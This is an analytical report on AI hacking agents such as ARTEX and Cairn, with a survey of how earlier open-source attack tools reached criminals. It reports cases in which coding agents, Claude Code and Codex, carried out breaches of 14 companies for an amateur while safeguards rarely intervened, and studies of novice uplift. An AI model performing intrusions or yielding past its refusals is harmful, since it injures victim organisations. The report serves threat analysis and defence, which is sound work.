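State-linked groups and ordinary criminals both adopted these frameworks within a few months. Cisco Talos concludes that ARTEX's users are largely financially motivated criminals and groups with links to China. The FBI's August date covers "a variety of malicious cyber actors", so it doesn't show whether criminals or state-linked groups were first.

The usual labels make it hard to separate government hacking from crime for profit. Security companies often use "China-nexus" to mean some connection to China, not necessarily to its government. Greig's story on the FBI alert quotes Amazon using a similar phrase for groups that stole access to AI models and tried to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which looks like crime for profit. Microsoft makes a stronger claim about Storm-0940, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese government. In October,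 a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of the incidents.

Attribution is also uncertain in the South Korean case. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, citing prompts written in Chinese and the use of ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool. The prompts are reasonable evidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, but the use of ARTEX is not, since anyone could download it. The evidence of a financial motive is stronger, because the attacker had asked an AI model about markets for stolen Korean data.

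Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda had both been active since 2021, long before ARTEX existed, so these were experienced attackers adding a tool to an existing operation. Cornelißen's summary suggests that Vapor Panda used ARTEX to gain more footholds in less time, not to take on a new mission. The short lag for ARTEX is therefore mainly evidence of how fast capable groups adopt a new tool, and people with little skill may take longer. Security companies name groups independently, so the two names could refer to some of the same people, in which case adding the victims together would count some twice.

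### How reliable is the record?

A "first known misuse" is the first one that someone detected and reported. If the FBI's dates are right, the recorded lag for ARTEX is therefore the longest the true lag could be.

Detection has depended heavily on attackers' mistakes. Vapor Panda's control server intermittently exposed its tools, target files and agent transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). IT Brew reports that Unit 42 found another campaign because the attacker's agent had accidentally opened its own files to the internet. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, also describe campaigns whose agents left distinct traces. Attackers who left no such traces would be missing from the record or appear in it as ordinary hackers.

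The attacker in the accidental exposure was using Hermes Agent, an open-source framework outside the four in the table. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July, so attackers were already using agents by the time ARTEX came out. Without ARTEX, some of the same groups would probably have used something else.

Errors can run the other way too. ABC News notes that "ARTEX" has become a name for the whole class of AI hacking tools, which makes it likely that some attacks blamed on ARTEX involved different software. In a notice of 5 December, FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the bureau tries to help organisations tell them apart, but concedes that rapid automated queries may occur with ARTEX and other frameworks alike. ("Super intelligence" is the notice's term for what most agencies would call AI.)

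Most of the numbers come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise how many organisations were targeted. But their reports are not just advertising. Microsoft volunteered that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and Palo Alto's Unit 42 stressed that ordinary defences such as patching still work. Outside confirmation varies between cases. The South Korean breaches led to official investigations and ConnectWise visibly suspended services, but Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or victim in the reports on Vapor Panda.

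Government warnings provide less independent support than they seem to. The FBI's November alert repeats the three-hour figure that Microsoft had published three weeks earlier, and its count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles comes from the scanning company Censys. That count is about as large as ARTEX's star count before its withdrawal, whereas OpenClaw had roughly five stars for every exposed copy in late March. The difference may mean that people who wanted ARTEX were unusually likely to run it, or that its users were worse at hiding their consoles. Some of the exposed consoles may belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

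The Italian and Swiss warnings add some evidence of spread. Italy's cyber incident team said that agents had combined minor weaknesses into complex attacks and adapted as they went, including when used by attackers with little organisation behind them. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre said that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, though this is a rough measure of installation and doesn't show how many were used in attacks.

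The FBI's December notice draws partly on victims' reports and the bureau's own investigations, which makes it more independent than the November alert. It lists about 100 internet addresses and many signs of an attack, but doesn't count incidents, victims or successful breaches. The number of addresses can't replace those counts, because one attacker can use many addresses and, according to the notice, addresses change hands. The notice dates AI-driven campaigns to "at least October 2026", two months after the date in the November alert. The later date seems to apply to a broader set of attacks on critical infrastructure, and probably doesn't correct the earlier one.

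There is also no good baseline for judging how much ARTEX and similar tools have added to hacking overall. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive who was seeing more active attacks than ever and a Google analyst who said some incident response firms were turning cases away. It also describes an attack that infected about 178 major websites in under a day, apparently without AI, so speed and scale alone don't prove that an attacker used an agent. Estimating the added harm would require counting intrusions the same way before and after July 2026, with some check on which tools the attackers used in each.

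## Can people without hacking skills use AI hacking frameworks?

People without hacking skills can run AI hacking agents, and can probably use them to break into poorly protected systems. There is much less evidence that they can make money this way and avoid arrest. These are three separate claims, and each needs different evidence:

- A novice can start the tool. Watching a few novices do it is enough to show this.
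- A novice succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. This takes a comparison with similar people who lack the tool, ideally chosen at random. Researchers call the difference "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.
- A novice profits and avoids arrest. This takes records of payments and prosecutions, and some idea of how many novices tried.

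There is little doubt that people without hacking skills can use AI hacking frameworks. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who attempted contest tasks with a framework called Cybersecurity AI. The student explored many strategies and spent little time on each. This single case shows a novice operating such a framework, but without a comparison group it can't establish whether the framework made the student more capable.

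### The amateur who breached 14 companies

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an unusually detailed record of an amateur attacker's work. He had been using a server belonging to an acquaintance of the group as a base, and the acquaintance discovered this and copied his files before cleaning the server. The files held more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Neither agent is an AI hacking framework, so he carried out these breaches with general-purpose software.

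The agents did most of the technical work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker typed vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. Safeguards rarely interfered. OALABS counted nine policy violations flagged by Claude and one by Codex, though both models were at least a generation old by then.

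He was much worse at protecting himself. He asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. He also kept his agents on a stranger's server, which is how the logs reached OALABS. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

There is no sign that he made money. He asked the agents what the stolen data might be worth, and most of their refusals came at this stage. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that he tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that OALABS found no evidence of sales or extortion, although he could have sold data without telling an agent.

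This case is good evidence that someone with little apparent skill can carry out real breaches with agents. It is weaker evidence that agents made him more capable, because nobody knows what he could have done alone. OALABS inferred his lack of skill largely from his prompts, but an expert in a hurry might also write a prompt as short as "recon this". He had also repeatedly hijacked other people's Claude installations, which suggests he wasn't a complete beginner, unless an agent helped him with that too.

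### The campaign that cost about $5,000

A second case, from October 2026, involved Cairn. The original research, *Inside Cairn* by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge (Snorre, 2026), found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably in criminal use. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects in total, appeared to belong to the same Chinese-language operation. The case is often described as one hacker working on a small budget.

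Reuters investigated the campaign using these findings. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that from 25 September, a single operator's agents tried to breach more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops, and breached sites belonging to over 100 companies, a success rate of roughly one in twelve. The victims included the manufacturers Deere, Cummins and SharkNinja (Colliander, *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, 2026).

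News reports give the campaign's cost in three ways. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the total at about $5,000, Colliander gives about $50 per successful break-in, and Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives around $5 per project. The figures agree, since 100 break-ins at $50 each come to $5,000 and 1,100 projects at $5 each come to $5,500. But all three probably come from the same estimate, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

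The low cost doesn't show that the operator lacked skill. Snorre doesn't rate the operator's ability but describes extensive automation in how the agents received their tasks. A typical task came with a list of shops already checked for high traffic and a working checkout. Whoever set this up knew which targets were worth attacking. The operator may be more than one person, because Snorre sometimes refers to a "group".

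It is also unclear whether the attacker made money from the campaign. Snorre concludes that the attacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to profit from it later. Reuters could not determine whether the attacker had stolen any data.

### What happens when researchers give novices AI help

Experiments can supply the comparison that these cases lack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant one, a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's code.

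Other evidence comes from "capture the flag" contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Tang, Janis and colleagues observed players at a university contest for *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a much larger online contest.

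| Study | Participants | Comparison | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Half had no AI | Three complete attack chains | On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices making 101 attempts | Internet access only | Eight separate tasks | AI-written code took novices 0.88 steps further on average |
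| Tang and colleagues | 41 players with an AI assistant | No group without AI | 17 challenges in 24 hours | 85% of players with neither AI nor security expertise solved one challenge or none |
| Help Net Security on NeuroGrid | 120 AI-assisted teams | 958 human-only teams, not randomised | 36 challenges in 72 hours | About 73% of AI-assisted teams and 46% of the others solved at least one |

Only the RAND trial tested complete attacks, and it used practice systems that nobody was defending. Its estimates of how much AI helped were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI, so the results on those chains provide little evidence about differences between the groups. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started and staying motivated. Refusals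 by the AI also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The result from Che and colleagues is clearer but covers less of an attack. The 95% confidence interval for the extra steps is 0.16 to 1.71, which excludes zero. A task-by-task analysis found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The weaker participants gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time anyway.

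Together, these experiments suggest that the AI chatbots of 2025 helped novices modestly with parts of an attack but seldom helped them complete a difficult one. None of the experiments tested whether a novice could sell stolen data or evade the police.

### Why agents may change the result

The RAND trial gave people chatbots, so participants still had to decide what to ask and act on the answers. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

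They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but researchers ran the agents, and they may have been better than novices at noticing when a process had hung. In one instance, a model also built on progress an earlier model had left on the target, so not every run started fresh. Repeating the original trial with novices using current agents would answer the question much better.

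The follow-up changed both the model and the software around it, so it can't show which mattered more. Tang and colleagues' tests on the university contest's challenges help separate the two, because their autonomous agents used the same models that the players could use. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, for less than $100. Many players had limited the models with poor prompts, whereas the agent wrote the prompts itself. But when the researchers gave that agent a much weaker model, its score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100. A novice seems to need both a capable model and a framework that can direct it.

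Data from student contests are consistent with this. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of contest records and found that the median time to a first solve of a hard challenge had dropped to five minutes in 2026. The records are observational, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the contests or the students.

A novice may not need a hosted model either. The amateur in the 14-company case used Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites an estimate that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 has hacking abilities between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

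### Do novices or experts gain more?

The FBI said in its November alert that ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once (reported by Greig). This is a judgement about what the tool makes possible. The best-known ARTEX campaigns don't illustrate it well, since experienced groups ran several of them. Amazon's researchers observed smaller groups running several campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before, but small groups can be highly skilled.

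Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes a broader case for worrying about novices, calling modern AI "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. The essay also argues that small open models are as good as frontier models. That claim is too strong for hacking, given the lag that Epoch AI describes, but an open model doesn't have to match the frontier to be enough for a novice attacking an unpatched system.

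The opposing view is that skilled groups gain most, because they know which targets matter and how to use what they steal. The best evidence for this is Cisco Talos's study of logs that hackers had left exposed. It found that weaker users got "substandard results", with tools they could barely update or improve, while AI was "a true force multiplier" for sophisticated attackers. OODA Loop's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that people testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised hacking models found that using them might still require significant human expertise. They tested earlier models than those available now, so the need may already have shrunk.

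The NeuroGrid contest offers mixed evidence on whether AI helps less-skilled teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. But according to Help Net Security, AI-assisted teams had a larger advantage in solve rate across all participants (3.2-fold) than among the top 5% (1.69-fold). The pattern reversed for speed, with AI making the elite teams several times faster and the average team slightly slower. The rankings also reflect contest results rather than prior skill, so low-ranked teams aren't necessarily novices.

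Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. AI may improve novices' chances of completing a break-in more than experts', since experts could often manage one already. But experts probably gain more in the value of what they steal, because a foreign ministry's files are worth little to someone who can't use or sell them. AI can also advise on how to profit from a break-in, and the amateur did eventually get a list of ways to make money. But a novice would still need to find a trustworthy buyer and a safe way to receive payment, and much of cybercrime is routine work of this kind.

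Novices could also matter through their numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the change in the volume of attacks as:

Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, without AI)

If AI doubled both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one made, there would be four times as many attempted attacks, even if nobody became more skilled. In this model, attack volume rises most for phishing and data breaches by low-skilled attackers, and falls for top-tier espionage when attackers use the best AI of the time. The scale of Vapor Panda's espionage campaign seems to conflict with that projected fall, though the group may not belong in the model's top tier.

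### Which attackers become visible

Both the 14-company and the 100-website cases were discovered because the attacker left files or control panels exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the logs behind the Talos study were also exposed by accident. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another exposed server, from an operation with more than 900 successful exploits.

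This can make amateurs look more common than they are. If amateurs ran 10% of AI-assisted campaigns but were ten times as likely as experts to leave their logs exposed, they would account for just over half of the campaigns that researchers discover this way. These numbers are illustrative, and the real difference in carelessness may be smaller, since Vapor Panda exposed its files too. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels, but assumes that state hackers know how to secure them.

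News outlets are also more likely to report on a novice who breaches 14 companies than on one who gives up after an evening of error messages, so published cases can't show how often novices succeed. They also can't show how often novices escape arrest, because someone who stole quietly and left no logs wouldn't appear in them. Companies that host models could help estimate the success rate, since they can see failed attempts as well as successful ones, but they can't see what a novice does with an open-weight model at home.

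## How did earlier open-source security tools reach attackers?

Unskilled attackers relied on other people's code long before AI agents existed, and much of that code came from the security profession. Metasploit (2003) is a free, open-source collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of particular software flaws. Mimikatz (2011), also open source, extracts passwords and other credentials from Windows computers. Cobalt Strike (2012) is a commercial product that lets testers control machines they have already entered, to imitate a real intruder. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have pirated it widely.

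### How long attackers took

Cobalt Strike has the clearest dates of the three. In July 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency said that pirated copies had been criminals' "go-to" intrusion tool since the mid-2010s. That suggests a lag of roughly three years between release and routine criminal use, although the agency was looking back over a decade and didn't explain how it dated the start.

For the other tools, the evidence supports only an upper limit or a related date. The table also includes Sliver and Brute Ratel, two newer tools similar to Cobalt Strike.

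| Tool | Release | Dated evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | 2003, free | The espionage group Turla was using it by about 2018 | At most 15 years |
| Mimikatz | 2011, free | Researchers had tied it to several hacking groups by 2020 | At most 9 years |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012, sold to vetted buyers | Criminals' "go-to" tool since the mid-2010s | About 3 years to routine use |
| Sliver | 2020, free | 800 attack servers in the second half of 2023 | At most about 3 years |
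| Brute Ratel | 2020, sold | A pirated copy leaked on underground forums in 2022 | About 2 years to the leak |

The upper limits on the lags for Metasploit and Mimikatz are too loose to show how fast attackers adopted them, and the true lags were probably far shorter. The *Obtain Capabilities* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many groups that have obtained these tools, but a listing doesn't show when a group first used them.

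Selling a tool only to approved customers doesn't seem to have kept it from criminals for long. Cobalt Strike's vetting failed within a few years because criminals could steal and alter older versions. It would be unfair to compare these lags with ARTEX's shorter one of about a month, because ARTEX's lag runs to the first known misuse and Cobalt Strike's runs to routine use.

Once attackers had these tools, they kept using them. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 control servers in 2020, the machines from which attackers command infected computers. Cobalt Strike accounted for 1,441 of them and Metasploit for 1,122. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike ran on more than half of the servers linked to offensive security tools in 2025. Metasploit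 came second with over 10%, 22 years after its release. Some of those servers may belong to legitimate testers.

### Borrowed code inside malware

Server counts miss borrowed code that attackers build into their own programs. To find this code for *The OST map*, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer compiled leading open-source attack tools in many configurations, recorded the patterns each version left in the finished program, and searched for those patterns in millions of malware samples. This works better than searching for names or messages, which attackers can easily delete.

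The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Litvak checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports. (A summary by the hosting company KoDDoS (2020) gives a total of 129.) Attackers most often adopted tools for controlling a computer remotely and libraries for running code inside another program's memory. KoDDoS reports that Mimikatz dominated among tools for moving between machines on a network.

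Litvak found users at every skill level and sorted them into three groups. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable attackers, mainly criminals, customised what they took. The most skilled, often working for governments, combined public tools with their own. They needed free software less, but it gave them anonymity. If a Turla break-in failed, for example, investigators found only traces of Metasploit, which anyone could have used.

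The study shows that public attack code reached a wide range of attackers, but not how much harm its publication caused. Litvak started from leading tools and from attackers whom security companies had already identified, so his map can't give the share of all malware that borrows code. It also can't show what these attackers would have done without the code. Publication may have made the most difference to the people who copied code they didn't understand, because they, unlike a government agency, probably couldn't have written their own.

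### Does publishing exploit code cause attacks?

Exploit code for a single flaw is easier to study than a whole toolkit, because databases record when people disclosed the flaw and published the code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years. Only 3,164 had public exploit code, and about 4.1% of flaws acquired it within a year. When code appeared, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits came out much later.

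Newer data show a very different delay. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found a median of 610 days between disclosure and the first public exploit. Their sample contains only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and they date public exploit code from its earliest record, which can be later than its release. These differences may explain part of the gap between the two medians, but it is unclear how much.

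Public exploit code is associated with attacks. Of the 3,758 exploited flaws in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 36% had a public exploit, about nine times the share Householder and colleagues found among flaws in general. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different databases and periods. Nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public exploit on record.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses this association. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, built the first version to estimate the probability that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that the current system estimates this probability for the next 30 days and includes public exploit code among its inputs. *SecScore* (2024) reports that the number of inputs grew from 16 in the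 first version to 1,477 in the third. Over the same period, the system's F1 score rose from 0.299 to 0.728. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system catches more exploited flaws with fewer false alarms. The third version drew on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, and in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) it performed better than the simpler rule of fixing the flaws that Metasploit covers.

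EPSS helps companies decide what to fix first, but a good predictor need not be a cause. Dangerous flaws in popular software attract both exploit writers and attackers, so the two would appear together even if neither influenced the other. The difference in attack rates between flaws with and without public code therefore has two parts:

P(A₁ | X) − P(A₀ | no X) = [P(A₁ | X) − P(A₀ | X)] + [P(A₀ | X) − P(A₀ | no X)]

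X means somebody published exploit code for the flaw. A₁ is an attack when the code is public, and A₀ is an attack when it isn't. The first bracket is the effect of publication. The second is the difference that would exist even without publication, because exploit writers chose the more attractive flaws.

The second part can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive to attackers, who exploit half of those and 1% of the rest, whether or not anyone publishes code. Exploit writers publish code for 50 of the attractive flaws and 10 of the others. Attackers then exploit about 42% of the flaws with public code and under 4% of those without it, a ratio of almost twelve to one, even though publication had no effect.

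Attacks can also come before published exploit code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers were using 97 of them before a fix existed, so they may not have needed published code to start. Some exploit writers learn about a flaw from the attacks.

Bad dates can also create a false link between the release of exploit code and attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one of their data sources had logged the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. In those records, attacks appeared to begin on the day the code came out. Another 1,041 dates were days when a catalogue added a large batch of old cases, sometimes years after the attacks began.

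### Designs that come closer to an answer

One solution is to follow the same flaws over time, which controls for fixed differences between flaws that appeal to attackers and flaws that don't. Bilge and Dumitraş did this in 2012 with data from 11 million computers, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This is strong evidence that public information can spread an attack from a few attackers to many. But disclosure also reveals that the flaw exists and often comes with a patch that attackers can study, so the rise can't be attributed to exploit code alone.

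Whether the exploit code or the patch appears first also seems to matter. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), a study by the security company and the research firm Cyentia Institute, tracked how quickly organisations patched each of 473 exploited flaws and how quickly attacks spread between organisations. Attackers gained an average of 47 days when the exploit code came before the patch. A later analysis, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, found that defenders were ahead most of the time when the patch came first, but largely lost that lead when it didn't.

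The 47 days may overstate the effect of early publication. Flaws whose exploits appear before a patch might be unusually hard to fix, or already under attack, and the comparison doesn't account for those differences. Exploits also rarely appear before a patch, as Kenna's Ed Bellis acknowledges (Bellis, in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap*).

A natural experiment can deal with selection better by comparing groups that an outside event affected differently. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used Anthropic's decision to give a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Chinese firms couldn't obtain it. Comparing the change in each group removes differences between them that stay constant over time.

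Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Much of that fall comes from the increase in disclosures, since doubling them halves the share if attackers exploit the same number of flaws. The unchanged number is the more useful result, and it suggests that revealing more flaws does not necessarily produce more attacks.

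Mosk's study still doesn't test the release of exploit code. The firms mostly disclosed flaws in their own products and kept fixing them as quickly as before, which is much safer than publishing a working attack against someone else's unpatched software. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. The most reliable test would be to publish exploit code at randomly chosen times and compare the attacks that follow. None of these studies did that, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

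### The crackdown on Cobalt Strike

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware that relied on pirated copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. One of the worst of these attacks forced Ireland's health service, an organisation of over 100,000 people, offline in 2021. Microsoft later said that hackers had used pirated copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

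On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, permission to disrupt the servers behind these copies. They could seize internet domains and have US-based IP addresses taken offline, and the order also covered future takedowns, according to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023). The case rested partly on copyright, because criminals had altered both companies' code. Microsoft expected the criminals to return, and a company lawyer called the plan "advanced persistent disruption" in TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023).

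Police joined in the following year. The National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus from 24 to 28 June 2024, after two and a half years of work with foreign police and private companies. Investigators flagged 690 copies at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years, and that the average time from detecting a copy to removing it had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra didn't publish the numbers behind the 80%, and it has an interest in showing that it can control its product.

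Independent counts also fell by about 80%, but mostly after Fortra's announcement. They come from Spamhaus, which tracks malicious internet activity and publishes half-yearly counts of the control servers it observes. The figures below are from the editions of its *Botnet Threat Update* for early 2024, late 2024, late 2025 and January to June 2026.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
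|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

Spamhaus counted 3,737 Cobalt Strike servers in late 2024, the last half-year before Fortra's announcement, only about a third fewer than in late 2023. Fortra and Spamhaus must be measuring different things. An 80% fall to 3,737 would mean Spamhaus had counted about 18,700 Cobalt Strike servers in a half-year before the crackdown, but its total for all malware in the first half of 2023 appears to have been only about 16,700.

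Operation Morpheus had no lasting effect visible in these counts. Nearly all of the 41% drop in early 2024 came before the operation, and the count then rose for two half-years in a row. But the counts may understate what the takedowns achieved, because an attacker who loses a server can set up another, which Spamhaus also counts. Fortra's removal times would better measure this pressure on attackers. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) also concluded that police action against malicious servers often had only a temporary impact.

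The big fall came in the first half of 2026, when Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104. Sliver is a free tool that the security company Bishop Fox released in 2020, and attackers later adopted it as an alternative to Cobalt Strike (Darktrace, 2024). If every new Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server, the switch would explain just under half of the loss. The number of control servers of all kinds fell by 30% in the same period, so some of the remaining loss may have causes that aren't specific to Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus couldn't tell whether disruption or a change of tactics was responsible.

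Other trackers differ from Spamhaus on when attackers moved to substitutes. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) shows Sliver and Brute Ratel rising in 2024, when Spamhaus saw Sliver fall. Recorded Future saw Sliver lose its fifth place among offensive tools in 2025, when Spamhaus saw it grow quickly. In October 2025 The Hacker News reported that a growing number of attackers, some with ties to Russian ransomware gangs, were using AdaptixC2, another open-source tool.

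The crackdown therefore seems to have hindered attackers more than it stopped them. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC predicted at the start that it would strain criminals' resources without halting their operations (Pallardy, in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*). Capable groups could switch to Sliver, which had been free for three years when the court issued its order. Novices may have lost more. The National Crime Agency says that Cobalt Strike's training guides and videos let criminals use it with little skill or money. A substitute may be harder to learn, but nobody has measured the effect on novices separately.

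### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Unlike software that criminals write for each other, these tools have many lawful users, and security professionals have argued for years about whether to publish them. Litvak (2020) sets out both positions in *Advanced Pasta Threat* and observes that neither side has much evidence. Supporters say that public tools educate defenders, keep testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Critics reply that publication gives attackers free capabilities they would otherwise have to pay to develop.

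The best evidence for publishing these tools is that it helps defenders detect them. Defenders can study a public tool before anyone uses it against them. In Dark Reading's *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020*, a Recorded Future analyst called the amount of documentation on how to detect such tools a "hidden benefit". In Litvak's work, Intezer searched for one open-source library and found malware from the Lazarus hacking group that had gone almost undetected. The search would not have worked if the group had written that part itself.

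Supporters also argue that attack tools get flaws fixed. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (2020) argues that when defenders find a weakness using an attacker's methods, they can repair it before a real attack. Mosk's results support the idea that better tools help defenders find and fix more flaws. But Anthropic had restricted the model to selected firms, so the results could equally support giving powerful tools to defenders first.

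Kenna Security found that releasing exploits before a patch was available did not make companies fix the problem more urgently. This counts against the stronger version of the argument, that publishing an exploit pressures companies into fixing the flaw. Together with the 47-day advantage for attackers, it is a good reason to wait for the patch before publishing an exploit, even if the exact number of days is unreliable. It is a much weaker reason to withhold exploit code once the patch is out, since defenders in the Cyentia data usually kept their lead when the patch came first.

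Complete toolkits are harder to judge, because no patch makes them obsolete. Litvak was unsure about publication in general but had particular doubts about tools for controlling hacked machines, since they "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion". Testers need those features too. Whether publishing the tools does more good than harm therefore depends on how many defenders and how many attackers lack a substitute, and nobody has good figures for either group.

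## What do malware kits and leaked malware code show?

Malware written by criminals for other criminals has reached unskilled users in two ways. Some rent it as a service from a seller who updates the software and may also run the servers. Others copy code that was leaked or given away. Police can arrest a service's operators and seize its servers, which may cut off all its customers at once. They can't do that to leaked code, but anyone who copies it has to do the work a seller would otherwise do.

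### The Blackhole exploit kit

An exploit kit is a package of exploits for flaws in web browsers and their add-ons. People can pick up malware just by loading a page connected to the kit, often on a hacked legitimate site. According to Microsoft's security report for late 2013, criminals had sold such kits since 2006, but the early ones took considerable expertise to use. That changed about four years later with the 2010 release of Blackhole, which suited people with limited technical skills.

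*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) measured how far the trade had spread by then. The researchers collected 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google and a crowd-sourced list, and ran the roughly 10,000 malware programs behind them in a sealed test environment. About 47% of the domains that victims first visited led to an exploit kit, and 28% led to Blackhole. The kits delivered at least 32 families of malware, so a few kit makers were supplying a wide range of criminals.

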